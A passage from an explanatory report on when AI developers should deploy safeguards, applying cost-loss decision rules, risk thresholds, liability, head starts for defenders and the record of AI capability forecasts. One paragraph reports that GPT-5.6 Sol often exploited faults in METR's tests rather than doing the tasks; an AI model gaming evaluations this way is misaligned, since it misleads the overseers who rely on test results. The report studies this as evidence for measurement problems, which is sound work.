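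Models passed the written test years earlier than forecasters expected, which makes p too low. They then gave novices less practical help than forecasters expected, which makes L too high. Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a future trial found that language models multiplied novices' success rate by five. The median answer was 0.7%, which is 0.4 percentage points above the starting figure. A $1 billion safeguard that removed that whole increase would have an action probability of about 25%, twice the earlier action probability.

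### Whose costs and whose losses

The biological example includes every death, whoever bears the loss. A self-interested developer would count only its own losses, such as those from lawsuits or departing customers.

Go back to safeguards that cost 10 and stop a loss of 100, and suppose that only 20 of the 100 would fall on the developer. Its private cost-loss ratio is 10/20, or 0.5, while society's is 0.1. Without a forecast, it would never protect, because the base rate of 0.2 is well below 0.5. With a forecast, it would protect only after a warning. The average expense per model would be:

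| What the developer uses | Expense to the developer | Expense to society, developer included |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| System A | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| System B | 2.9 | 10.1 |

Either forecast helps society, but the developer prefers B. Choosing B over A saves the developer 0.3 per model, while society loses 3.7. The developer would switch to A if it had to bear a little more than 26 of the 100 in damage, and it would then act on that forecast just as society would want. In this example, a law that made developers liable for about a quarter of the damage would be enough.

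Competition raises the private ratio further. When a developer delays a release, it loses some sales to rivals. Society loses little from this, because those customers still get a model. If these lost sales made up 6 of the protection cost of 10, society's cost would be 4 and its action probability only 0.04.

Rivals can also reduce the loss that protection averts, for society as well as for the developer. If there is an even chance that a competitor will soon release an equally dangerous model without safeguards, protecting this one averts only about 50, and the action probability doubles to 0.2. This reasoning is correct for each developer but dangerous when all of them use it. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count their competitors' expected releases as part of the existing risk, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. They think regulators should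 ideally set the limits, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives.

### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Many industries set a limit on risk directly. In American aviation, for example, a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a risk threshold and propose using it to set capability thresholds.

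A regulator or developer would first decide how much risk of a given harm is acceptable. Analysts would then trace how a model's abilities could lead to that harm, and find the level of ability at which releasing the model without safeguards would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and it is paired with safeguards that should bring the risk back under the limit. Converting the risk limit into a capability threshold is worthwhile because testers can measure a model's abilities much more reliably than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. For the same reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform where thresholds are set, but not to be the only basis for them.

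Unlike the cost-loss rule, a limit on risk doesn't depend on the cost of safeguards. Suppose a regulator will tolerate an expected loss of at most 5 per release. With L at 100, a developer may release without safeguards only if p is 0.05 or less, which is half the action probability in the running example. If safeguards reduce the loss to 20, the developer may release with them as long as p is no more than 5/20, or 0.25. Above that, it has to hold the model back or find better safeguards.

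Some regulators account for cost by setting two limits on risk. Above the higher limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. British nuclear regulators, for instance, treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

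Limits can also reflect a particular dislike of large disasters. Under the Dutch nuclear rules, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer, whereas a rule based on expected deaths would require it to be only ten times rarer. A developer that took this view of pandemics would act at a lower probability than C/(L − R).

### Thresholds that developers would share

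If each company sets its own threshold, a cautious one can lose customers to a careless one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes minimum thresholds for all developers to share. When every company has to protect at the same point, protecting no longer sends customers to a less careful rival, so its cost to the company comes closer to its cost to society.

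One estimate of the extra harm AI could do through cyberattacks compares the expected harm with and without AI for several types of attack, and adds up the differences. The expected harm for each type is the number of attacks in a year multiplied by the share that succeed and the average damage done. The total is then scaled according to who can use the model. For a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, open to the public, the extra harm comes to about $68 billion a year. To get below $1 billion, a reference figure from a Californian law, a developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

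These numbers are rough. They are based on an estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each type of access themselves, and the numbers exclude any help that AI gives to defenders. Anterola and colleagues rely only on the broader finding that the figure for public access would exceed $1 billion across that whole range.

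A model crosses the proposed cyber threshold by completing a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network using no more than 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). This threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures. No model completed the attack within the token limit before 2026. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten and Mythos Preview in six.

Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the result. But with the Clopper–Pearson interval they chose, a single success is always enough to meet that requirement. A model that succeeds 5% of the time therefore has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 64% chance in twenty. Anterola and colleagues do say that testers should fix the number of attempts beforehand.

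They conclude that nobody can yet set a comparable threshold for biology. Existing tests are too easy for current models, cover only part of the path to an attack, or come from a single company. There is also hardly any record of sophisticated biological attacks to check estimates against, so the figures, including the 12% above, remain structured guesses.

For AI that automates AI research, they use speed instead of harm estimates. A model would cross their threshold if it sped up AI progress to at least five times the trend for at least three months. By the time anyone could confirm this, the field would have made as much progress as it used to make in 15 months, so the threshold gives no lead time.

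### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also choose who gets a model first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) study this choice in *The Oracle's Gambit* for AI models that can find software flaws. Such models help both attackers, who exploit the flaws, and defenders, who fix them. In the paper's mathematical model, the developer chooses how many weeks defenders have the new AI model while attackers have only the previous one.

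Attackers and defenders each have to complete a series of steps, and a better AI model raises their chance of completing a step in any given week. Attackers need to find a flaw and write a program to exploit it, or work backwards from a published fix. Defenders need to find the flaw, then write, test and release a fix, and full installation takes about nine more weeks.

Defenders gain little when both sides get a better model, because defenders have more to do. Moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 and only reduced the defenders' losses from 13.8 to 13.2, where one unit is the damage from a week's attack on a flaw that nobody has fixed. When only the defenders had Mythos Preview, their losses fell to 9.5 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26.

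When there were two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also varied their estimates of what each model could do, and ran the calculation for four successive upgrades. In 80% to 95% of the runs, depending on the upgrade, a head start of some length was better than either releasing the model immediately or withholding it from everyone.

The case for a head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks specifically. GPT-5.1 estimated what the models can do by playing a panel of five imaginary experts. Nobody measured the losses from delay, and Landolt and colleagues chose a value from the range in which a head start of intermediate length is best. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start was 12 weeks.

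The developer in this model also counts all of the defenders' losses. A developer that counted only a fifth of them would act as if delay were five times as bad, and so would choose a shorter head start. Landolt and colleagues accept that a developer may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society, and they leave competition between developers for later work.

They also assume that the developer knows what its model can do, so they give no probability at which to act. Early access for defenders would be one of the lighter safeguards for a developer that isn't sure. It delays the public release but still allows some use of the model, so it could be worth doing at a probability too low to justify withholding the model altogether.

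### Fixing the rule in advance

A developer can decide long before a release at what probability it will act, or leave the decision to whoever is in charge at the time. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) argues for deciding early. Under an if-then commitment, a developer whose model has a certain dangerous ability must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay if they aren't ready. People who disagree about when such abilities will arrive can still agree on what to do if one appears.

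An if-then commitment requires safeguards if a model has a certain ability, but developers usually have only a probability that it does. Two companies could sign the same commitment, and one might add safeguards at a 10% probability while the other waits for 90%. A complete commitment would also specify the probability at which the developer must add them.

A rule written early will often be slightly wrong by the time it applies. Suppose a developer has promised to protect whenever p is above 0.1, and the cost of safeguards then rises from 10 to 13, which raises the right action probability to 0.13. If the forecast is 0.12, the developer must still spend 13 to avoid an expected loss of 12, which wastes 1. Such mistakes are small because any forecast between the old and new action probabilities is close to break-even.

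A developer with no rule might have staff who are eager to launch and argue a forecast down from 0.18 to 0.09. The developer then releases without safeguards and accepts an expected loss of 18 to save 13, which leaves it worse off by 5 in expectation. On these numbers, a slightly outdated rule does less harm than a biased judgement. The rule would do more harm if circumstances had changed a lot, for example if someone had published the weights of an equally dangerous model and safeguards no longer averted anything.

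Koessler and colleagues suggest one option in between, in which exceeding a limit could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release. The rule would then determine who has to review the decision, and people could still consider anything the rule had missed.

Humanitarian agencies have gone further by tying payments to forecasts. Donors and agencies agree in advance on the sum, the recipients and the forecast that will trigger payment, so nobody has to appeal for funds during the emergency. In Bangladesh in 2020, United Nations agencies used a two-stage trigger for floods on the Jamuna River. They began preparing when a forecast put the chance of a severe flood above 50%, and paid out when a second forecast, about five days ahead, confirmed the danger. The World Food Programme sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of roughly 23,000 households.

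*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared these households with similar ones that received nothing. Those that got the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. Three months later they were still eating better, and they had lost fewer possessions. Since the other households got no cash at all, the comparison mixes the benefit of having money with the benefit of having it early, so it doesn't establish how much the forecast itself was worth.

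A trigger of 50% would be much too high for someone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. That trigger makes more sense for a fund that can pay out only once, because money spent on a false alarm can't be used for the next flood. The two stages follow the same logic as graded safeguards, where cheap preparations come first and the expensive step is taken only when the forecast is more certain.

Fixed triggers are easier to justify for floods than for AI releases. Money sent ahead of a flood that never comes still goes to poor families, whereas a needless six-month delay to a release may help nobody. Hydrologists also have decades of river records to test a trigger against. And the agencies that paid out in Bangladesh had nothing to gain from a reassuring forecast.

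## How accurate forecasts of AI capability have been

The track record of AI capability forecasts is about five years long and consists mostly of predictions about test scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) traces it back to 2021, when Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, asked professional forecasters to predict progress on two hard benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Their predictions were far too low. Forecasters' predictions were too low again in his 2023 contest, and those of AI experts were even lower.

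### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in those fields. Others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds. By September 2025, when the institute published its scoring, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

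| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

One such surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because things with a 21% chance should happen about one time in five. But good forecasts should err in both directions, and all four of these results were higher than expected. The four errors probably aren't independent, because language models improved at all these tasks together, and one misjudgement about the speed of that improvement could explain all four.

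The participants were too optimistic about two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, about 30 times the actual amount.

On resolved questions in their own fields, the experts were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, but the two groups' AI forecasts would have led to different decisions. If each row of the table had been a capability threshold, a developer with an action probability of 0.1 would have protected in three of the four cases using the experts' forecasts (a hit rate of 0.75) and in one using the superforecasters' (0.25). These cases provide no false-alarm rate because all four events happened.

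Most forecasters in the tournament did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy considerably, but the median still showed no advantage over extending the trend.

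### Forecasts for 2025

A more recent group of forecasters did better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X. They were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

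| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Forecast rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
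| Cybench (hacking competition problems) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |

Four of the five forecasts were too low, but two of those were almost exactly right. All five were much closer than a guess that nothing would change. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast "fairly close" when the best known score was 66.3%. A later correction raised that score to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error.

The FrontierMath result makes the forecasters look more accurate than they were. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The 40% in the table combines both groups.

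On Cybench, where the median was 20 points too low, some forecasters expected the problems to stay hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores that might bring them unwelcome attention. The median was too high on SWE-bench Verified, where forecasters reasoned that companies were training hard for the test and that scores tend to climb quickly to the top once they start rising. Faulty questions may have held the result down. Epoch AI doubted this, but in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and judged that at least 59.4% of those, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct answers.

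The forecast for Cybench, the hacking benchmark, was 20 points too low, while the one for software repair was seven points too high. A developer could not have corrected both by adding the same amount, and it would not have known beforehand which forecast to raise and which to lower. The Cybench forecast was the worst of the five, and it would also have mattered most to a developer, since hacking is the closest of the listed abilities to a dangerous one.

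Some respondents also gave a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. About 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified did contain it, compared with 70% for Cybench. The average across the five benchmarks was 81%, so the group was very well calibrated, although people answering the same question tend to be right or wrong together.

The same people were worse at predicting events outside the tests. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

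### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

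According to a comment below the post, the set had only 15 problems, so the 33% score means five correct answers and the 14% forecast means about two. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time would get at least five right by luck about one time in 20, and many models were tested, so a lucky score was more likely. The experts' forecast was very probably too low, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how far off it was.

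In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. They predicted the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that the best model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

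The question runs to the end of the year, so the final error isn't known yet. If the horizon kept doubling every 207 days, roughly its old pace, from that May figure, it would be close to 7 hours by year's end, about twice the experts' median.

The experts had assumed something like that old pace for 2026. An increase in task length from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December requires one doubling about every 216 days. But the median expert also thought AI wouldn't manage 8-hour tasks until 2030, which implies that growth would then slow to one doubling about every three years. Medians from separate questions needn't fit together perfectly, but a slowdown this large still needs an explanation.

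The panel also predicted when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting, as measured by a test called ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives median forecasts of 2028 from the superforecasters, 2030 from the experts and 2033 from the public. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published an analysis suggesting that AI had already matched the superforecasters, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

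A tie is a weaker result than the one the panel had been asked about, and some of the superforecasters had warned that an early AI win on this test wouldn't mean much. The human scores date from 2024, and many questions concern weather, sport and share prices, where access to data matters more than judgement. Dominus (2026) adds that by August no entrant, human or machine, had beaten the market prices supplied with the questions by more than luck could explain, given that 527 had tried.

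### Extending METR's trend

Trend extrapolation beat most of the people in the 2022 tournament, so the natural next step is to extend a trend in AI capability directly. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains why this is difficult with ordinary benchmarks: a test hard enough for the models of 2027 may not exist yet, in which case there are no past scores to extend.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) puts tasks of every difficulty on one scale, the time they take skilled people. METR timed people on software and reasoning tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. Human time predicted the models' success well, with models nearly always completing the short tasks and usually failing the long ones. METR fits a curve to each model's results to find the task length at which it succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon.

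The figures Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, collects run from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Growth of this kind has a roughly constant doubling time, T. If the horizon is now h, it will reach a higher level, h*, after

T × log₂(h*/h)

Extrapolating the trend in time horizons has worked fairly well over short periods. In the second half of 2025, *AI and Biological Risk* projected that time horizons would grow from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes to 8 hours by around April 2026, assuming a doubling every four months. Opus 4.6 seems to have passed 8 hours two months earlier. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more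 than about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too low, as she describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

Her forecast is hard to score because the measurement has become very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is below the estimate of about six hours for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, and the upper end is far beyond anything she thought likely. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

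METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often exploited faults in the test instead of doing the task. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those attempts. METR (2026) found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

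METR published updated results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but lagged on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful.

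### From a doubling time to lead time

A developer wants to know how long it has before a model crosses a threshold. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous ability arrives when the time horizon is ten times what it is today. A tenfold rise takes 3.32 doublings. METR originally estimated a doubling time of about seven months, while its January 2026 revision gave 89 days for the period since 2024 (88.6 before rounding). Newsroom America gives four months. If safeguards take a year to build and the developer starts today, the outcomes are:

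| Doubling time | Time until a tenfold rise | Safeguards are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 294 days | 71 days too late |
| 4 months | 404 days | 39 days early |
| 207 days | 688 days | 323 days early |

Forecasts based on the fastest and slowest growth rates differ by 394 days, which is longer than the time needed to build the safeguards. Data on past models can't show which rate will hold. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, because much of the recent gain came from increased spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), which can't keep growing so fast once it makes up a large part of total spending.

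Suppose the developer gives the 89-day rate a 30% chance and the 207-day rate a 70% chance, and plans its next release in a year. The model will have crossed the threshold by then only if the 89-day rate holds, so p, the probability of crossing, is 0.3. That is above the action probability of 0.1, so the developer should start building safeguards now.

The starting point is uncertain too. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 times the bottom, a difference of 3.6 doublings. That is nearly 11 months of progress at the fast rate and more than two years at the slow one. Nobody knows whether the dangerous ability arrives at ten times today's horizon, either. If it arrives at twenty times, the developer has one more doubling, which takes 89 days at the fast rate or 207 at the slow one.

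### Benchmarks and thresholds

*AI and Biological Risk* used the time horizon to estimate when AI could help experts develop new biological weapons. It assumed this would be possible once AI could reliably do tasks that take experts eight hours, which it forecast for late 2026. But its author calls software tasks a very weak proxy for biological ability at best, and even models that scored high on the virology test didn't clearly help novices in the laboratory trial.

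Even within software, models do worse at real work than on tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. In February, METR had estimated that Opus 4.6 could complete about 50% of 12-hour tasks. If the length of real task that models complete half the time is nearer three hours than 12, the difference is two doublings, or between six and 14 months of lead time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extending METR's line greatly overstates what AI can do in real research and that the gap is widening, though OpenAI's success rate also doubled in seven months. The comparison between the OpenAI and METR figures is rough because they come from different tasks and models.

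Forecasts can also be too low. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own work on research was probably responsible for most of the increase. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

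The AI Digest survey came closest to forecasting thresholds directly, because it asked whether OpenAI would raise its own risk rating in each of four areas during 2025.

| Rating change | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy, low to medium | 65% | Yes |
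| Persuasion, medium to high | 40% | None: OpenAI dropped the category |

The three forecasts with an outcome have a Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. All three were still good enough for a developer with an action probability of 0.1, because each would have led it to protect. A developer that waited for 50% would have been unprepared on biological and chemical weapons, probably the most dangerous area of the four.

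These outcomes record how OpenAI rated its models, which isn't quite the same as what the models could do. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A company can raise a rating because it can't rule out an ability, so forecasters have to predict the company's caution as well as the model's skill. Outside testers don't necessarily settle whether a model has the ability either. METR (2026) noted that its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold".

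None of the tournaments, surveys and reviews described here gives hit and false-alarm rates for threshold crossings. The three rating changes would yield a hit rate of 1 for a developer that acts when the forecast probability reaches 10%, and two-thirds for one that acts at 50%, but three cases are too few to rely on. They yield no false-alarm rate, because the rating changed in every case. Without both rates, a developer can't calculate V for its own cost-loss ratio, even if its forecasters have good benchmark scores.

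## Acting now or waiting for the next forecast

A developer that gets a forecast in March will usually get another before it releases the model in the autumn. The rule used so far, to protect whenever p is above C/L, leaves out the option of waiting for the next forecast before deciding.

*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss model to include the choice between acting now and waiting. Its example is an outdoor event planned for Saturday. Cancelling on Thursday costs a little, cancelling on Friday costs more, and bad weather on the day costs the most. Friday's forecast should be better than Thursday's, but an organiser who waits for it can no longer cancel at Thursday's price.

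Safeguards for an AI model can work the same way. If the developer orders them in March, its engineers can build them at a normal pace, but if it waits until June, it may have to pull staff off other projects or postpone the launch. The developer might also be waiting for a test of the finished model instead of another forecast.

### The cost of waiting

Let C2 be the cost of protecting now, two steps before the event, and C1 the cost of protecting after the next forecast, one step before it. The choice is interesting when C2 < C1 < L, where L is the loss.

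Once the next forecast arrives, the developer faces the ordinary decision and should protect if the probability of a crossing is above C1/L. It can't know today what that forecast will be, but it can estimate two probabilities:

- p′ is the chance that the next forecast will be above C1/L, so that the developer protects late.
- p̂ is the chance that the model crosses the threshold anyway if the next forecast is below C1/L.

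A developer that waits will pay C1 with probability p′. With probability 1 − p′ it will release the model without protection, and it then has a p̂ chance of losing L. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

p′C1 + (1 − p′)p̂L

Protecting now is cheaper if C2 is less than this. Solving for p′ gives the condition for acting early:

p′ > (C2 − p̂L)/(C1 − p̂L)

(The preprint's first inequality is missing a minus sign, but its rearranged version matches this one.) If late protection costs no more than early protection, the right-hand side is 1, so the developer should never act early. If late protection is extremely expensive, the right-hand side is close to zero, so even a small chance of needing protection is a reason to act now.

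Today's probability of a crossing affects the condition through p′ and p̂ but doesn't appear in it directly. Two developers who both put that probability at 20% today could rightly make different decisions, because one expects a much better forecast next month and the other doesn't.

### Waiting for System A or System B

Suppose it is March and the developer in the running example knows only the base rate of 0.2. Safeguards cost 10 if it orders them now and 15 if it waits until June, when one of the two warning systems will report on the model. In June it will order them if the probability of a crossing is above 15/100, or 0.15.

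With System A, it would add safeguards only after a warning, which comes for 24 models in 100. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 7.6, made up of 3.6 (0.24 × 15) for late safeguards and 4 for the crossings that A misses.

| Forecast due in June | p′ | p̂ | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.24 | 0.053 | 7.6 | Wait |
| System B | 0.11 | 0.101 | 10.65 | Protect now, for 10 |
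| Perfect forecast | 0.20 | 0 | 3.0 | Wait |

Waiting for System B is a mistake because even a "no warning" result leaves an expected loss of 10.1, more than the developer would have paid for safeguards in March.

The ordinary rule would have the developer protect in March whatever was due in June, since 0.2 is above the action probability of 0.1. With System A on its way, that wastes 2.4 per model. The action probability for March has to rise to allow for the better information to come. If today's probability is p, System A will give a warning with probability 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p), and it will miss a crossing with probability 0.2p. The cost of waiting is then

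15 × [0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)] + 100 × 0.2p = 1.5 + 30.5p

This is more than 10 only if p is above about 0.28, or above 0.19 if System B is due instead. The same developer, with the same costs, should therefore act at 10%, 19% or 28%, depending on which forecast, if any, it expects next.

The case for waiting weakens as late safeguards become more expensive. With System A due, the expected cost of waiting is 0.24 × C1 + 4, which reaches 10 when C1 is 25. If C1 is above 25, the developer should protect in March.

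Waiting may also be dangerous in itself. Jewson and colleagues' event organiser risks nothing before Saturday, but a thief could steal a model's weights while the developer waits for June, or staff could misuse the model inside the company. An average crossing costs 32 if the developer waits for System A, because four times in five it pays 15 and otherwise it loses 100. A crossing that does its damage before June always costs 100, which is 68 more. One model in five crosses, so if a share q of crossings come too early for the June forecast, the cost of waiting rises to

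7.6 + 0.2 × 68q = 7.6 + 13.6q

That exceeds 10 once q is more than about 18%.

### Tests on temperature forecasts

To apply their rule to the weather, Jewson and colleagues had to estimate p′ and p̂ on the day of the earlier forecast. They simulated many versions of the later forecast, using past errors to judge how far it might move. They estimated p′ as the share of simulated forecasts that would lead to a cancellation, and p̂ as the average chance of bad weather in the rest.

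They compared the rule with three simpler strategies: always waiting for the later forecast, always deciding on the earlier one, and applying the ordinary cost-loss rule to each forecast. "Bad weather" meant a temperature in the top 30%, as for a race that the organisers would cancel in a heatwave. Cancelling late cost between 0.1 and 0.6 of the loss, and up to 1.6 times as much as cancelling early.

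In 10,000 simulated cases, no simpler rule beat the new one, and for most combinations of costs the new rule beat them all. The simulated data met all of the rule's assumptions, so this was a check on its reasoning. Jewson and colleagues then used real forecasts for Stockholm, made 108 and 36 hours ahead and covering 2,760 summer days from 1989 to 2018. The new rule was again the best overall. But when late cancellation cost 0.5 or 0.6 of the loss, applying the ordinary rule twice sometimes did better, which they attributed mostly to noise in the smaller sample. They had also chosen forecasts three days apart to make the benefit easier to see, so the benefit would presumably be smaller with forecasts a day apart.

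The rule helped most when acting early, acting late and not acting at all were all reasonable. When early cancellation was very cheap, for example, the ordinary rule did almost as well.

*Decide now or wait for the next forecast?*, a 2022 conference abstract by Messori, Jewson and Scher, argues that forecasters should consider publishing information on how their forecasts tend to change, so that users can calculate whether to wait. Anyone forecasting AI capabilities for a developer could do the same. A developer told only that the chance of a crossing is 20% can use the ordinary rule but can't make that calculation.

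### More than two forecasts

With a longer series of forecasts, the developer can work backwards from the last one. It first finds the cheapest action for every message that the last forecast might bring. The results show what it would cost, on average, to reach that stage without having protected. It can then compare this figure with the cost of protecting one stage earlier, and so on back to today. This is backward induction, the core of a method called dynamic programming that the mathematician Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. At each stage,

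expected expense = the smaller of (cost of protecting now) and (average expected expense at the next stage)

Suppose the developer will get a message from System A in June and another, equally accurate one in August, when safeguards will cost 20. Suppose also that errors in the two messages are independent. In August, the developer should protect if the probability of a crossing is above 0.2.

- After a warning in June, the probability is 0.667. Even if August brought no warning, the probability would fall only to 0.31, so the developer would still protect. It may as well do so in June for 15.
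- After no warning in June, the probability is 0.053. Releasing without looking at the August message has an expected loss of 5.3. Waiting for it costs 3.8, made up of 2.7 for safeguards after an August warning and 1.1 for crossings that both messages miss.

As of March, the expected loss from waiting is 0.24 × 15 + 0.76 × 3.8, or about 6.5. The August message therefore lowers the expected loss by about 1.1 from the 7.6 found earlier. If it only repeated June's errors, it would not lower the loss at all.

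Regnier and Harr (2006) did this calculation for hurricanes in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*. A naval commander in Norfolk, Virginia, can send the fleet to sea ahead of a storm, but this is expensive, and pointless if the storm turns away. Forecasts arrive every six hours, and at each one the commander can either prepare or wait.

*The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability* (Lederer, 2008) describes Regnier and Harr's calculation. They divided the Atlantic into one-degree squares and used the tracks of 538 past storms to estimate how likely a storm in each square was to move to each of the others in the next six hours. In their model, preparing early cost a tenth of the loss it prevented, and the cost rose with delay until it equalled the whole loss when the storm arrived.

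Compared with applying the ordinary cost-loss rule every six hours, using backward induction to plan for future forecasts cut expected costs by up to 6% in Norfolk and up to 8% in Galveston, Texas. The savings were largest when preparations took between 24 and 60 hours, and some preparation times brought no savings. In 10,000 simulated storms, planning for future forecasts led to about a quarter fewer false alarms, but slightly more storms hit a target that hadn't prepared.

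These savings are much smaller than the 24% in the invented example, where waiting for System A cut the cost from 10 to 7.6. They also came from storms that behaved exactly as the model predicted, since Regnier and Harr used the same model to generate the storms and to choose the policy. The US National Hurricane Center's forecasts are more accurate than their model, which used only past storm tracks.

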